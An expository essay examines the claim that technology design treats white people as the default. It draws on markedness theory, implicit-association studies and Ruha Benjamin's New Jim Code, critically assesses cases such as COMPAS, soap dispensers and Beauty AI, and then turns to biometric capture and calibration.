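# Whiteness as a Default in Technology Design: The Argument of Ruha Benjamin and Others, and the Evidence of Harm

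## What it means to call whiteness a default

Whiteness as a default is the idea, in sociology and the study of technology, that the makers of many devices, datasets and programs take white people as the standard human case, usually without deciding to, and that people who differ from this standard then get worse results or come to harm. The American sociologist Ruha Benjamin (2019), in *Race after Technology*, gives an everyday example of an unstated standard. She begins an undergraduate course on race by having the students talk about their names. Many of the white students assume that the exercise is not about them. "I just have a normal name," one will say, or will mention a grandfather and add that there is no interesting story. Benjamin answers that a normal name has as much culture and history as any other, and seems plain only because people measure other names against it.

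Designers can treat bodies the way these students treat names. An engineer might test a sensor on colleagues, most of whom have light skin, and report that it works on people. The specification doesn't say that the sensor is only for white people, so a buyer with dark skin may be the first to discover that it fails on dark skin. Benjamin places such cases within what she calls the New Jim Code, technologies that reproduce racial inequality while seeming more objective than older discrimination. The critique combines a claim about meaning, that people treat "white" as the absence of race, with a claim about results, that machines made on that assumption fail everyone else. A reader can accept the claim about meaning and still doubt the claim about results for a particular machine.

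### Marked and unmarked

The idea that one member of a set can stand for the whole set comes from linguistics, where it is called markedness. Nikolai Trubetzkoy and Roman Jakobson developed it around 1930, starting with speech sounds. German speakers distinguish *d* from *t* by voicing, the vibration of the vocal cords, except at the end of a word, where they say only *t*. *Rad* (wheel) and *Rat* (advice) therefore sound alike. Trubetzkoy treated voicing as a mark that *d* has and *t* lacks, and the unmarked sound is the one that remains when the contrast disappears. Jakobson extended the distinction to grammar and meaning. "Lioness" specifies a female, while "lion" can mean either a male or any member of the species, and the form of the word doesn't show which.

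Listeners tend to take an unmarked word in its narrow sense, even when it appears to include everyone. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026) cites experiments in which people who encountered a generic masculine form still thought of men, even when the experimenters had told them to interpret it as covering everyone.

The same pattern appears in words for groups of people. In *Unmarked categories*, John Q (2020) uses "hyphenated American" as an example where the linguistic and social senses of "unmarked" overlap, since some citizens get a prefix while others are simply called Americans. He also reports a suggestion that much of Donald Trump's support came from white men who used to be the unmarked category and now find themselves marked. If that is right, members of a group can notice when it loses its unmarked status.

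The British film scholar Richard Dyer did most to apply the idea to whiteness, in a 1988 essay and then in the book *White* (1997), a study of white people in photographs, films, advertisements and paintings. Kuchta's *The Dyer Straits of Whiteness* quotes his central observation: "whites are not of a certain race, they're just the human race." Dyer argued that this gives white speakers a particular authority, because they can speak for humanity without worrying about representing all white people, while audiences hear a person they think of as raced as speaking for that race. Toni Morrison and Edward Said had argued that white Western culture defined itself by contrast with non-white others. Dyer thought this true but incomplete, since it suggests that whiteness is racial only when someone who is not white is present, so he also examined images of only white people.

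Kuchta admired Dyer's readings of images but objected that his call to dismantle whiteness outright left white readers with little to do except renounce it. Dyer's evidence also has a limit when applied to technology. He chose and interpreted the images himself, and this method can show that a convention exists but not how widely viewers share it.

In *White Women, Race Matters* (1993), the American sociologist Ruth Frankenberg drew on 30 life-history interviews with white women. Many of them used elements of white culture as an unspoken norm when they described other people, and thought of their own way of life as just regular. Frankenberg concluded that whiteness is nonetheless a specific set of cultural practices, which the women lived by every day and mostly did not name. Thirty interviews cannot show how common this is, or for whom whiteness is unmarked. Frankenberg herself later came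 to regard unmarked whiteness as something of a mirage, because people of color have seldom had trouble seeing it.

### Testing the idea on the word "American"

Psychologists have tried to measure the habit, usually with the implicit association test, introduced in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* (Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz, 1998). A participant sorts words or pictures as fast as possible using two keys, each of which serves two categories. Most people sort faster when pleasant words share a key with flowers than when they share one with insects. Psychologists use this difference in speed to measure how closely a person associates the categories that share a key.

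Thierry Devos and Mahzarin Banaji applied the method to nationality. Their six studies, published as *American = White?* (2005), compared African, Asian and white Americans. Participants were told that every face they would see belonged to a US citizen, then matched the faces to the categories "American" and "foreign", according to PsyPost's *the psychological link between whiteness and americanness begins in childhood*. In the implicit tests, participants associated both minorities with being American less strongly than they did white Americans. *Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results* reports that 135 students were also asked directly how American each group was, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("absolutely"), thinking only of citizens who were born and lived in the United States. They rated white Americans highest, Black Americans second and Asian Americans lowest, although they also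 said that all groups deserved equal treatment.

In two of the studies, participants explicitly rated a minority as more American than white people, but their reaction times still showed a stronger association between "American" and white. African American participants did not show this effect, but Asian American participants did, so it is not simply a preference for one's own group. Among white participants, the effect was stronger in those who identified more strongly with the nation. Another paper, *Whites Are Granted the American Identity More Swiftly than Asians*, concludes that the habit of equating "American" with white works as an "automatic accessibility bias", meaning that white examples come to mind more readily.

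This is decent evidence that many Americans think of a white person when they hear a national label that doesn't mention race, but weaker evidence about why. White people made up about two thirds of the US population in 2005, and the students' ratings put the three groups in the same order as their population sizes. Familiarity alone could produce some of the result, though the African American participants live in the same country, and their results suggest that familiarity isn't the full explanation. Differences of a few hundredths of a second in keyboard responses are also only indirect evidence about how people make design decisions.

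### Whether "whiteness" explains anything

Historians took up the concept in the 1990s, chiefly to ask why white workers in the United States had so rarely allied with Black workers, and by 2001 they were arguing over it. In *Whiteness and the Historians' Imagination*, the labor historian Eric Arnesen collected definitions from the literature and called the concept "a blank screen" onto which scholars project their own meanings. In a study of Chicago after the First World War, whiteness meant racial hatred, so Eastern Europeans who stayed out of Irish American gang violence were "abstaining" from whiteness. In a history of Rocky Mountain skiing, it meant a glamorous Europeanness. Karen Brodkin tied it to jobs, arguing that Jewish immigrants became nonwhite because they did menial, badly paid work. Noel Ignatiev held that the white race included only groups that did "white man's work", and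 then defined that work as the work closed to African Americans.

The complaint matters because if whiteness means privilege, saying that whiteness caused someone's privilege explains nothing. Arnesen also objected that scholars in the field favored the passive voice, writing that immigrants "were seen" as not white without saying who saw them that way.

Historians more sympathetic to the field had a related worry about context. Abraham Lincoln and the Confederate vice president Alexander Stephens both endorsed white superiority in the years around 1860, so that shared belief cannot explain why they were divided over slavery. The claim that Irish immigrants had to "become" white is also hard to reconcile with the naturalization law of 1790, which admitted only "free white persons" and under which the Irish became citizens.

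Six scholars answered Arnesen, who replied in *Assessing Whiteness Scholarship* that they showed how wide the range of opinion was. Barrett, who had co-written the passage on Chicago, responded in *Whiteness Studies* to the charge of fuzzy definitions and three others. He argued that a serious analysis of white working-class racism was long overdue and that David Roediger, the most prominent of the whiteness historians, had done much to advance it. Hattam (2001) credited the field with treating class as a matter of identification, giving race a history and making the nation central, but found it inattentive to what is specific about ethnicity. Three years later Munro, in *Roots of 'Whiteness'*, conceded that some of the scholarship was poor but defended Roediger's. These defenses rest more on particular historians' findings than on the term "whiteness", which has not regained acceptance everywhere.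 A historian of race writing in *Salmagundi* reports that serious historians have "overwhelmingly rejected" whiteness as a category of analysis.

Critics of technology face the same problem, but they can avoid it in a way labor historians could not. A device has a specification, a group of people its makers tested it on, and error rates. A critic can say who served as the standard, who set it, and how it harmed others before using the word "whiteness". Arnesen's objection applies in full when a critic blames white supremacy for a badly adjusted sensor without first establishing those facts.

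### Four things that go by one name

Part of the elasticity comes from using a single word for separate facts.

Sociologists use "whiteness" to mean a social position and the norms and advantages attached to it. The philosopher Charles Mills, whom Arnesen quotes, distinguishes whiteness as appearance and ancestry from whiteness as a set of power relations, and imagines a world in which another color had held the same position. In *Whiteness Studies*, Amanda Lewis asks researchers to consider both its cultural and material sides. This social position can affect how people are treated even when no one sees their skin. Benjamin cites an experiment in which job seekers with white-sounding first names got 50 percent more callbacks than equally qualified ones with Black-sounding names, though employers saw the applicants only on paper.

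Light skin is a physical trait that only partly overlaps with the social position of being white. Many people whom Americans class as Asian or Latino, and some they class as Black, have lighter skin than some people they class as white. An optical sensor responds to pigment and light, not to social categories. Even pigment is hard to judge from a picture. Balestrio notes that lighting, camera and background can shift a person's apparent tone by more than one step on the Monk scale, a ten-step chart of skin tones.

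A group can also be the default because it is the local majority. A company that tests its product on whoever lives nearby will fit it to white people in Denmark and to Han Chinese people in Shanghai, and some face recognition programs built in East Asia do not make the extra errors on East Asian faces that are common in Western programs. Where white people are the majority, a product may favor them because of their numbers, their status or both, and the fact that it favors them does not show which.

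The race of the developers may help cause a default, but it is not part of the definition. A white team can avoid the fault by recruiting a varied group of testers, and a Black engineer who buys a sensor calibrated on light skin will pass it on. Benjamin says explicitly that her account is not about racist programmers, and she judges technology by its outcomes, whatever its makers believe.

### Five senses of "default"

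Much of the technology in dispute consists of classifiers, programs that assign each input to a category. A classifier might label an email as spam, a mole as malignant, or two photographs as showing the same person. Programmers usually train a classifier rather than write its rules by hand. They collect examples labeled with the right answers, called training data, and the program adjusts its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels, so what it learns depends on what the examples contain.

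Most classifiers produce a score first and a category afterward. A passport gate might compare a traveler's face with the passport photograph and compute a similarity between 0 and 1. Someone has to choose the threshold, the score above which the gate opens. With a threshold of 0.80, an impostor who scores 0.83 gets in, while a passport's rightful owner who scores 0.76 because the photograph is old does not. Raising the threshold to 0.90 stops the impostor but also turns away more rightful owners. Applying the same threshold to everyone can still affect groups differently. If two strangers from one ethnic group tend to score higher against each other than two strangers from another group do, impostors from the first group will get through more often.

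With these terms in hand it is possible to say where in a system a default can sit.

The default can be the people for whom makers calibrate an instrument, adjusting it until its readings are right for them. Dyer's example is color film, whose makers judged the color by a white face, often a woman's. Dyer wrote, as quoted by Kuchta, that film and cameras did work better with light-skinned people "because they were made that way, not because there was no other way."

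The default can also be the group that makes up most of a dataset. If 80,000 of the 100,000 faces in a training set have light skin, the classifier has four times as many examples of light-skinned faces as of all others, even if every camera was faultless. Only testing can show whether it makes more errors on the other faces.

An overall accuracy score can hide a program's failures on a smaller group, because the larger group's results dominate it. If a program is right on 99 percent of 900 light-skinned faces and 70 percent of 100 dark-skinned faces, its overall accuracy is (891 + 70) / 1,000, or 96.1 percent, which looks respectable. Developers trying to raise that score also have more reason to work on the larger group, where a gain of one percentage point adds nine correct answers, as many as a gain of nine points on the smaller group.

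The default in a formula is the baseline. Some medical equations have the form *y* = *a* + *bx* + *cB*, where *x* is a laboratory value and *B* is 1 for a Black patient and 0 for anyone else. The equation treats a white patient's result as the baseline and adjusts a Black patient's by *c*. Statisticians can reverse the coding to make Black patients the baseline without changing any prediction. The choice of baseline therefore harms nobody by itself, though it may reveal whom the equation's developers thought of as ordinary. Any harm comes from including *c* at all or from giving it the wrong value.

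Last, a default can be the kind of person a system produces when no one specifies a race. Balestrio gave two commercial image generators prompts such as "a person, photorealistic", 3,200 times in all, and more than 96 percent of the pictures were classed as showing a white person. None of these pictures can be counted as an error, because the prompts named nobody in particular. An objection to this kind of default has to rest on who is missing from the pictures and on a view of how often they should have appeared.

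## Ruha Benjamin's argument, premise by premise

Ruha Benjamin is a professor of African American studies at Princeton University and the founding director of the Ida B. Wells Just Data Lab, according to the speaker's notes for *The New Jim Code*, her Microsoft lecture. She spent part of her childhood in Crenshaw, a Los Angeles neighborhood, and opens *Race after Technology* with a memory of police helicopters flying low enough there to shake her grandmother's roof, according to The Nation's *The Racist Roots of New Technology*. In her first book, *People's Science* (2013), she argues that a California stem cell program silenced poor and disabled research subjects, although its stated aims included recognizing their concerns.

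"New Jim Code" adapts the title of *The New Jim Crow*, in which the legal scholar Michelle Alexander argued that American prisons and criminal records have created a new racial caste without any law that mentions race. ("Jim Crow", originally a character in a minstrel show, became shorthand for legal segregation in the South.) In her introduction, also titled *The New Jim Code*, Benjamin sets two conditions for the term: a technology reproduces existing inequities, and people promote it and see it as "more objective or progressive" than what came before. A shop that openly refuses Black customers meets only the first condition, as would a biased program that everybody distrusted. Much of her subject is therefore the trust that people place in machines.

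### The four forms

Benjamin distinguishes four forms of the New Jim Code and gives each a chapter. Engineered inequity amplifies hierarchies through designs that explicitly rank people. Her main example in the first chapter, *Engineered Inequity* (2019), is a beauty contest judged by computer programs. Default discrimination results when developers ignore social divisions and their products repeat them.

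Coded exposure concerns visibility. Photographic equipment may render dark skin badly, as happened when labs calibrated color with Kodak's Shirley cards, which pictured white women. Yet police cameras follow dark-skinned people closely. Benjamin calls this the problem of being "watched (but not seen)".

Technological benevolence covers products that companies offer as a remedy or a kindness. One firm in Benjamin's book predicts people's ethnicity from their names and addresses so that other companies can tailor advertisements to them. The firm says it is right 96 percent of the time. Williams (2020), in *Now to imagine a different world*, explains that companies buy such a service because legal limits, some of which grew out of civil rights legislation, often stop them from collecting data on ethnicity. An address is a good substitute because American cities remain so segregated.

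The forms are not clearly separated. Benjamin discusses a soap dispenser that fails on dark skin in the chapter on engineered inequity, though she doesn't suggest that its makers meant to rank anyone. The AAIHS review *Race After Technology* also classes an automated passport photo checker as engineered inequity. The checker mistook one Black woman's afro for a dark background and judged an Asian man's eyes to be closed. But the reviewer says the system was supposed to make processing better for everyone, which sounds more like default discrimination by Benjamin's definitions.

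### Default discrimination without a white default

Two of the main cases in the second chapter, *Default Discrimination* (2019), do not involve a white standard. One is COMPAS, a Northpointe program that scores defendants by how likely they are to reoffend. ProPublica reporters examined the scores of thousands of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and found that the program was wrong about Black and white defendants at roughly the same rate, but in different ways. It falsely marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants, and it more often marked white defendants who later reoffended as low risk.

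The questionnaire behind such a score covers criminal history, schooling, work, finances and neighborhood, but has no question about race. Benjamin argues that discrimination has shaped the answers to all of these questions, so the score partly measures how much racism a person has lived through. Even if developers built a risk score only from the records of Black defendants, it would still add points for unemployment and for living in a heavily policed neighborhood.

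Her other case is PredPol, which adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks to predict crime and gave police departments maps with red boxes around the predicted locations. Benjamin objects that police records show where officers have looked. If people commit crimes equally often in two districts, and officers in either one discover an offense for every ten hours on patrol, then 80 hours in the first district and 20 in the second will yield eight recorded offenses and two. A program that learns from these records will recommend sending four fifths of the patrols to the first district, and next week's records will seem to confirm the advice. The effect depends on patrols generating the records, so it should be weaker for crimes such as burglary, which victims report whether or not an officer is nearby.

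She also holds that a prediction can match the recorded crime rate and still be unjust, because selective policing helped produce that rate. Her position is consistent, but it complicates her use of ProPublica's figures. ProPublica counted a defendant as falsely flagged when the records showed no new crime, and those records come from the same police.

Evidence that risk scores or crime maps harm Black people therefore supports Benjamin's claim about ignored social divisions. Determining whether designers treat white people as the standard case requires separate evidence.

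### The argument in six steps

Benjamin does not present her argument step by step. Longworth, who reviewed the book for *Science & Technology Studies*, describes it as "less a sequential development of ideas than an exploration of theme" and quotes her admission that connections interested her more than comparisons. Luchs, in *From biased robots to race as technology*, found the analysis associative and the main argument hard to pick out from the examples. Still, the introduction and first two chapters contain a line of reasoning, which runs roughly as follows.

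1. Whiteness is the norm in American life, and as a norm it mostly goes unnoticed.
2. People design every product with some user in mind.
3. The unnoticed norm supplies that user when nobody chooses one deliberately, and designers then present the result as neutral.
4. The failures that follow are evidence about how the industry works, and not passing glitches.
5. None of this requires anyone to intend harm.
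6. Technical fixes and more diverse hiring are therefore not enough.

### Whiteness goes unnoticed as the norm

Benjamin opens her evidence for this step with the students who thought they "just" had normal names. She adds that going unnoticed is itself an advantage, because people whom others don't see as having a race can benefit from an unjust system without having to answer for it.

Benjamin's clearest example from technology is a 1957 article in *Mechanix Illustrated*, which predicted that by 1965 Americans would own robots to dress them and serve their meals. "We'll all have personal slaves again," it announced. As Benjamin points out, that "we" cannot include the descendants of the people Americans had enslaved. The writer assumed that readers were white without saying so. This is an example of whiteness as an unstated standard in writing about machines, though one article from the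 1950s can't show how engineers think now.

Benjamin limits the premise herself. In *The New Jim Code* she writes that colorblindness "is no longer even a prerequisite" for the discrimination she describes, because many companies now take careful note of race. Netflix, for instance, can show a viewer a poster featuring a film's Black supporting actors if the viewer's history suggests that it will appeal. She also observes that a vocal group of white Americans no longer wants to go unnoticed and asks to be recognized as white. An unmarked norm can explain a sensor that nobody tested on dark skin much better than it can explain advertising that sorts customers by ethnicity.

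### Every design has an intended user

Benjamin's evidence here comes from a former Apple employee who worked on speech recognition for Siri, the company's voice assistant. While his team was developing versions for Australian, Singaporean and Indian English, he asked his boss about African American English. His boss replied, "Well, Apple products are for the premium market." This was in 2015, a year after the rapper Dr. Dre sold his company Beats to Apple. Benjamin concludes that nobody can create something without an intended user, so calling a product's bias "unintentional" hides a choice.

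The story rests on one employee's memory of one conversation. If he remembered it correctly, the manager had a particular customer in mind but didn't overlook speakers of African American English, because the employee named the dialect and the manager rejected it on commercial grounds. The team wasn't working only for white speakers either, since it had included Singaporean and Indian English. The manager seems to have assumed that people who speak African American English don't buy expensive phones. Benjamin attributes the decision to racism and capitalism acting together, which fits the facts better than a norm nobody noticed.

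The premise is more clearly true of some products than of others. An engineer who designs a bolt may not picture any kind of person. But developers of a device that responds to voices, faces or hands have to test it on somebody. If it works on those people and goes on sale, they have served as its intended users, whether or not anyone thought of them that way.

### The norm enters the design as neutral

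In a widely shared video, a white man and a Black man try the automatic soap dispenser in a hotel, and it works only for the white man. Benjamin herself gives the physical explanation. The dispenser sends out near-infrared light and releases soap when enough of it bounces back from a hand. Melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs light, so a darker hand reflects less of it and may not trigger the sensor.

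Benjamin argues that the physics does not settle whether race played a part, because it does not explain why the maker chose this kind of sensor, whether other kinds would have worked on a wider range of skin, or how the fault got through development and testing. She is right that these are separate questions. Suppose that a pale hand returns 60 units of light, a dark hand 35 and the empty basin 10. A dispenser with its threshold at 50 serves only the pale hand, but at 25 it serves both and still ignores the basin. Physics explains why the dark hand returns less light, but not why someone set the threshold at 50. If a shiny basin returned 40 units, however, any threshold low enough to detect the dark hand would also release soap into an empty sink, and the maker would have needed a different sensor.

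Benjamin doesn't answer the questions she raises. She gives no information about the dispenser's manufacturer, its threshold or the people who tested it, so the case shows that the device failed and readers have to infer why. Careless testing on light-skinned staff is a likely explanation, but the video would look the same if the maker had known about the fault and shipped the product anyway. Benjamin compares the dispenser to the segregated water fountains of the Jim Crow South and suggests that the path "from restroom to courtroom" may be shorter than people expect. But segregated fountains were part of a system of laws whose declared purpose was to keep people apart, so the comparison fits the experience of the person left without soap much better than it fits how the exclusion came about.

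The Beauty AI contest is a richer case because its organizers advertised a neutral judge. Youth Laboratories, an organization based in Australia and Hong Kong, ran it in 2016 with several partner companies. Contestants sent in selfies without makeup, glasses or beards, and the programs assessed wrinkles, facial symmetry, skin color, age group, ethnicity and "many other parameters". Over 6,000 people from about 100 countries entered. All but six of the 44 winners were white, and only one finalist had visibly dark skin.

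The organizers reported with dismay that "the robots did not like people with dark skin." Their wording is a good example of a habit Benjamin describes in her introduction, in which designers build judgments into a system and then treat its racist results as if they came from somewhere else. The contest used deep learning, in which a program builds complicated patterns from simpler ones, and the developers had trained it on images that people had already labeled. As Williams puts it, there is no single kind of beauty, so the artificial judge reflects the designers' taste. Benjamin would add that it also reflects the preferences of everyone else whose data went into the training.

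White people made up 38 of the 44 winners, or 86 percent, but Benjamin does not say what share of the entrants were white, so we can't tell how skewed the result was. It probably was skewed, since entries came from about 100 countries and the organizers themselves thought something had gone wrong. A beauty contest also has no correct answer to compare the result with, as a soap dispenser does. *Discriminatory data*, a review of the book in *Radical Philosophy*, remarks that it isn't always clear how far technology can or does codify beauty. Still, Beauty AI supports this premise better than the dispenser does, because the organizers said in advance that the machine would judge and blamed it afterward.

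### Failures are evidence about the system

In November 2013 Allison Bland, a media specialist, was driving through Brooklyn when Google Maps told her to "turn right on Malcolm Ten Boulevard". The software had read the X in the name of the Black leader Malcolm X as a Roman numeral. Bland wrote on Twitter that this was how she knew there were "no black engineers working there".

Benjamin notes that the error came from solving a hard problem, getting a computer to read "X" as "ten", and that the programmers deserved applause for it on strictly technical grounds. Her point is that somebody decided Roman numerals were worth the effort, and apparently nobody checked what the rule would do to one of the best-known names in Black American history. She wants readers to treat such a glitch as a signal of how the whole system operates. She compares it to the black cat that crosses a hero's path twice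 in the film *The Matrix*, which turns out to mean that someone has altered the simulated world.

The case of the basketball team owner Donald Sterling illustrates the idea. In 2014 a recording of his racist remarks caused a national scandal. His documented refusals to rent apartments to Black and Latino tenants had gone on for years with little outcry, and a civil rights organization had even honored him during the lawsuit over them. Benjamin argues that people should have heard the remarks as a sign of the pattern. Treating software errors as signs of a pattern is a sensible way to find things worth investigating, but Sterling's refusals to rent were on record, and for Google Maps she has an error with no documented pattern behind it. Speech software mispronounces all sorts of names. To show that it neglects Black history, a researcher would have to test it on a few hundred streets and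 compare the error rate for streets named after Black Americans with the rate for the rest.

Benjamin's evidence is stronger for search engines, where she cites several failures of the same type. In 2016, people who searched Google for "three Black teenagers" got police mug shots, while "three White teenagers" brought up smiling young people. A graduate student who searched for "unprofessional hairstyles for work" got pictures of Black women. Searches for "Black girls" had once returned pornography, but by the time Benjamin wrote, they led to the founders of Black Girls Code and the #MeToo movement. She infers that the company had always had the technical means to do better but had lacked the awareness and the incentive. That inference is reasonable, because if a fault disappears after bad publicity, technical difficulty was probably not what had kept it from being fixed.

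A skeptic may raise the more general worry that nothing could count against this premise if it is confirmed both by machines that miss Black people and by machines that pick them out. Benjamin writes that the soap dispenser makes Black people invisible when they want to be seen, while police face recognition makes them "hypervisible" when they want privacy, and concludes that Blackness can be "both marginal and focal to tech development". Hopkins, reviewing the book, describes the same idea as a white default that leaves everyone else either deviant or invisible.

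Benjamin doesn't take up the objection in those terms, though her examples suggest an answer. A soap dispenser harms a customer by failing to detect them, while a police camera harms a passer-by by wrongly picking them out. The theory therefore predicts that people who aren't white will face more misses where a machine provides a service and more false alarms where it looks for suspects. It would lose support if a soap dispenser that its makers had tried only on white colleagues worked equally well on all skin, or if most of the innocent people a police system accused were white.

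She also leaves room for counterexamples. At the end of *Engineered Inequity* she asks whether every form of technological prediction or personalization has racist effects, and answers "Not necessarily." Her introduction allows that what people now know about the subject "may require a complete rethinking". But the next sentence calls racism "shape-shifting" and "adept at disguising itself", and a reader who accepts that can dismiss any machine that works well as racism in a better disguise. Benjamin chose most of her cases because something had gone wrong in them, so they can illustrate a pattern but can't show how common it is. Finding that out requires looking at devices that nobody picked for their failures.

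### No one needs to intend harm

The linguist John McWhorter made the best-known objection in *Time* magazine in 2016, after Google's photo software had labeled pictures of Black people "gorillas". He argued that machines cannot be racists because they have "neither brains nor intention". He said that nobody at Google had deliberately programmed the software to insult people, and that calling technology racist implies that its designers, and whoever hired them, are racists.

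Benjamin answers that McWhorter has assumed the point in dispute, that racism consists in a conscious wish to harm. Databases have no brains, she writes, and neither do courtrooms, banks or emergency rooms, yet legal codes, lending practices and medical care often produce racist outcomes. She imagines an indifferent insurance adjuster who enters credit scores into a formula without malice toward anyone. But the scores reflect decades of housing and economic policy through which the US government deliberately concentrated wealth among white Americans, and the adjuster's calculation passes the effects on. Benjamin draws on Charles Hamilton and Kwame Ture, who introduced the term "institutional racism" in 1967 and wrote that it can continue without white Americans consciously oppressing Black people.

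McWhorter and Benjamin disagree partly because he uses "racist" to blame a person and she uses it to describe the effects of an arrangement. Both could agree that Google had to correct its software. They differ over what else the company owes people, and on that question Benjamin has a good argument that doesn't depend on the word. It is close to the ordinary idea of negligence: once a discriminatory effect is known, those who have the power to change the design but carry on as before share responsibility for it. Companies take credit for the benefits of their products, including ones they did not foresee, so "lack of intention" does not excuse them when the products do harm.

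Another of her replies is weaker. She says that designers are guided by some purpose when they program a machine, "that is to say, intention". But McWhorter had denied only an intention to harm, and designers can have a purpose without intending harm. A company that designs a soap dispenser to sell, for example, may have no idea that it will fail for some users.

Luchs also criticizes the phrase "racist robots." Benjamin uses "robot" for any machine that performs a task, from soap dispensers to search engines. Luchs objects that this blurs important technical differences and makes machines sound like independent agents, an idea that Benjamin rejects elsewhere in the book. Benjamin says in a note that the phrase is a rhetorical device for opening the discussion. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2016) focus more narrowly in *When the Algorithm Itself Is a Racist*, looking for ethical harm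 in the basic components of software, even though some analysts had warned that algorithms at that level are not useful subjects for moral judgment.

In the second chapter Benjamin applies her claim that intent is irrelevant to an older technology, the low bridges Robert Moses built over Long Island's parkways in the mid-twentieth century. According to a famous account by Langdon Winner, the bridges kept out buses and so kept poor and non-white New Yorkers away from the beaches. Benjamin acknowledges that historians dispute the story, but she argues that whatever Moses intended, the way people build things reflects and reinforces social hierarchies. Historians dispute whether the story is true at all, however, as well as what his motives were, so it is an awkward choice for showing that effects matter more than motives. She follows it with a better documented example of how a design that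 shuts some people out can also hurt people its builder meant to favor. In April 2018 a charter bus carrying high school students home from a trip to Europe hit one of the overpasses, and six people were seriously injured.

### Why fixes and diverse hiring are not enough

Readers might conclude from Bland's tweet and the Google Photos case that technology companies need more Black engineers. WFAE (2016) reported that Alciné, the user who had complained about the "gorillas" label, thought the team had probably included no Black people. Google replied that it had tested the product on employees of different races and ethnicities. If so, testing on a mixed group was not enough to catch the fault, although the company didn't say how many people took part or what pictures they used.

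Benjamin expects hiring Black programmers to achieve less than people hope. A Black programmer works within the same ideas about race and the same commercial pressures as her colleagues, and even if she sees a problem, she may lack the power to correct it. The Siri story is a fair example, since an employee raised the omission and his boss overruled him. A better example is Jason Mars, a Black computer scientist who ran his own company. He thought it would be interesting to give his app a Black man's voice but decided against it: "First we need to sell products." Mars had the authority that the Apple employee lacked, but he still based his decision on his guess about what customers wanted. Benjamin also quotes a technology company's representative who said that if a racist society produces the training data, it won't matter who is on the team, but that the people affected should be on it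 anyway.

The examples show that awareness on a team does not guarantee a change in the product. Hiring may still have an effect. A Black engineer at Google might well have caught "Malcolm Ten" before Bland did.

Benjamin's case against technical fixes is strongest for systems that judge people by their past, such as COMPAS. A better formula would not remove the history of unequal policing and employment from a defendant's answers, and courts using a perfectly accurate forecast could still punish people for disadvantages they did not choose. Her case is weaker for devices that only have to detect a hand. If a dispenser's threshold is wrong, moving it fixes the fault completely, so her conclusion there depends on the further claim that companies that overlook dark skin once will keep overlooking it. The improved search results for "Black girls" show that a company can repair more complicated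 systems too.

Benjamin still makes largely the same argument. In a lecture at the Singapore Writers Festival on November 22, 2026, she discussed Britain's decision during the Covid-19 pandemic to use an algorithm to grade students who could not sit their A-level exams. Ong (2026), in *American scholar Ruha Benjamin on seeding a new reality with AI*, reports her as saying that students from working-class and more diverse schools received lower grades than wealthier, whiter students, and that the system reproduced the country's existing geographic inequities. This is default discrimination in the wide sense, with class as prominent as race.

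Benjamin also listed seven ideas that people should unlearn, among them that innovation is the same as social progress and that technology propels itself. She argued that the heads of technology companies benefit when the public believes that AI has a will of its own and that nobody can question it. She recommended starting with young people's education and drawing on fiction, such as Octavia Butler's novels, to imagine other futures. Little of this gives engineers a standard for testing a product. Luchs and Longworth had both found the same gap in the book. Longworth, however, thought it followed from Benjamin's view that the New Jim Code keeps changing its form, so any solution would have to fit its form at the time.

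## Pugliese and Browne on the white body as the biometric standard

About a decade before Benjamin's book, Joseph Pugliese and Simone Browne argued that biometric systems take the white body as their standard. These systems recognize people by measuring a face, a fingertip or an iris (the colored ring around the pupil). They are easier to investigate than the soap dispenser, because engineers divide the process into steps and count the failures at each one, whereas Benjamin could not say who had tested the dispenser or where its maker had set the threshold. More also depends on biometric systems, since a person the machine can't read may have trouble crossing a border or collecting a benefit.

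### How a system enrolls someone

To enroll in a fingerprint program, a traveler puts a finger on a glass plate, and a sensor records an image. Software either accepts the image or asks for another. It then reduces the accepted image to a template, a compact set of measurements such as the points where ridges end or fork, and stores the template in a database or on the chip of a card. At the gate, a second sensor takes a new image, and the software makes a second template, scores its similarity to the stored one, and checks the score against the threshold. A diagram in *Face Recognition*, by Grother (2026) of the US standards institute NIST, shows the same process for faces, with an early step in which the software finds and aligns the face in the photograph.

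If the sensor gets nothing usable, engineers call it a failure to capture. If no image ever passes the check or yields enough measurements, they call it a failure to enroll, and the person cannot use the system. Later, a poor image at the gate can cause a false non-match, or a stranger's score can be high enough to cause a false match. Early failures can make the system look more reliable than it is. Suppose 100 people apply, 20 cannot enroll, and the gate recognizes 76 of the other 80. The operator can truthfully report that the gate recognizes 95 percent of enrolled users, although the system works for only 76 of the 100 applicants.

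The quality check relies on an assumption about what a normal picture looks like. Valle's *When a camera thinks vitiligo is a bad photo* describes the problem for people with vitiligo, a condition in which patches of skin lose their pigment. The software may reject their photographs as flawed before comparing them with anything.

### Infrastructural whiteness

Pugliese, a cultural theorist at Macquarie University in Sydney, focused on the first step, capture. He introduced the term "infrastructural whiteness" in *Biometrics, infrastructural whiteness, and the racialized zero degree of nonrepresentation* (2007) and developed it in a book three years later. In *Securing Identities*, the social scientists Kloppenburg and van der Ploeg (2018) quote the book's claim that some capture technologies are "infrastructurally calibrated to whiteness". Pugliese meant that makers choose a camera's settings,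 such as those for lighting, to suit white skin, so the camera records the features of people who aren't white less well. Like Benjamin, he did not accuse the designers of racist thinking, and he regarded the bias as often unintentional and hidden.

The word "infrastructural" is useful because the fault can lie in the camera. If a camera underexposes a dark face, even the best matching software cannot recover detail that the camera never recorded. An engineer who examines only the software will find nothing wrong, and the official at the counter sees only that the traveler has "failed".

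Later work on calibration gives the idea some support. Engineers often adjust a camera's colors with a printed chart of 24 or 48 samples, of which two or five, respectively, represent human skin. According to Biometric Update's *Research indicates improved skin tone calibration can raise face biometrics accuracy*, two of the five skin samples on the larger chart fell outside the range of lightness that researchers had found in thousands of volunteers. The researchers also compared pictures of one person taken by different biometric cameras on the same day and in the same light, and the measured lightness of that person's skin ranged from 30 to 71. Because cameras differ this much, "calibrated to whiteness" may be true of only some of them, and a critic has to establish it for each device.

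### Digital epidermalization and prototypical whiteness

Browne, a sociologist of surveillance, started from the work of Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique. In *Black Skin, White Masks* (1952), Fanon recalled the cry "Look, a Negro!" and the feeling that a white gaze had fixed him as an object. On a train in France, other passengers left two or three seats free around him. Fanon learned from these reactions what his skin color was supposed to mean. He called this process epidermalization, which Browne defines in *Introduction, and Other Dark Matters* as "the imposition of race on the body".

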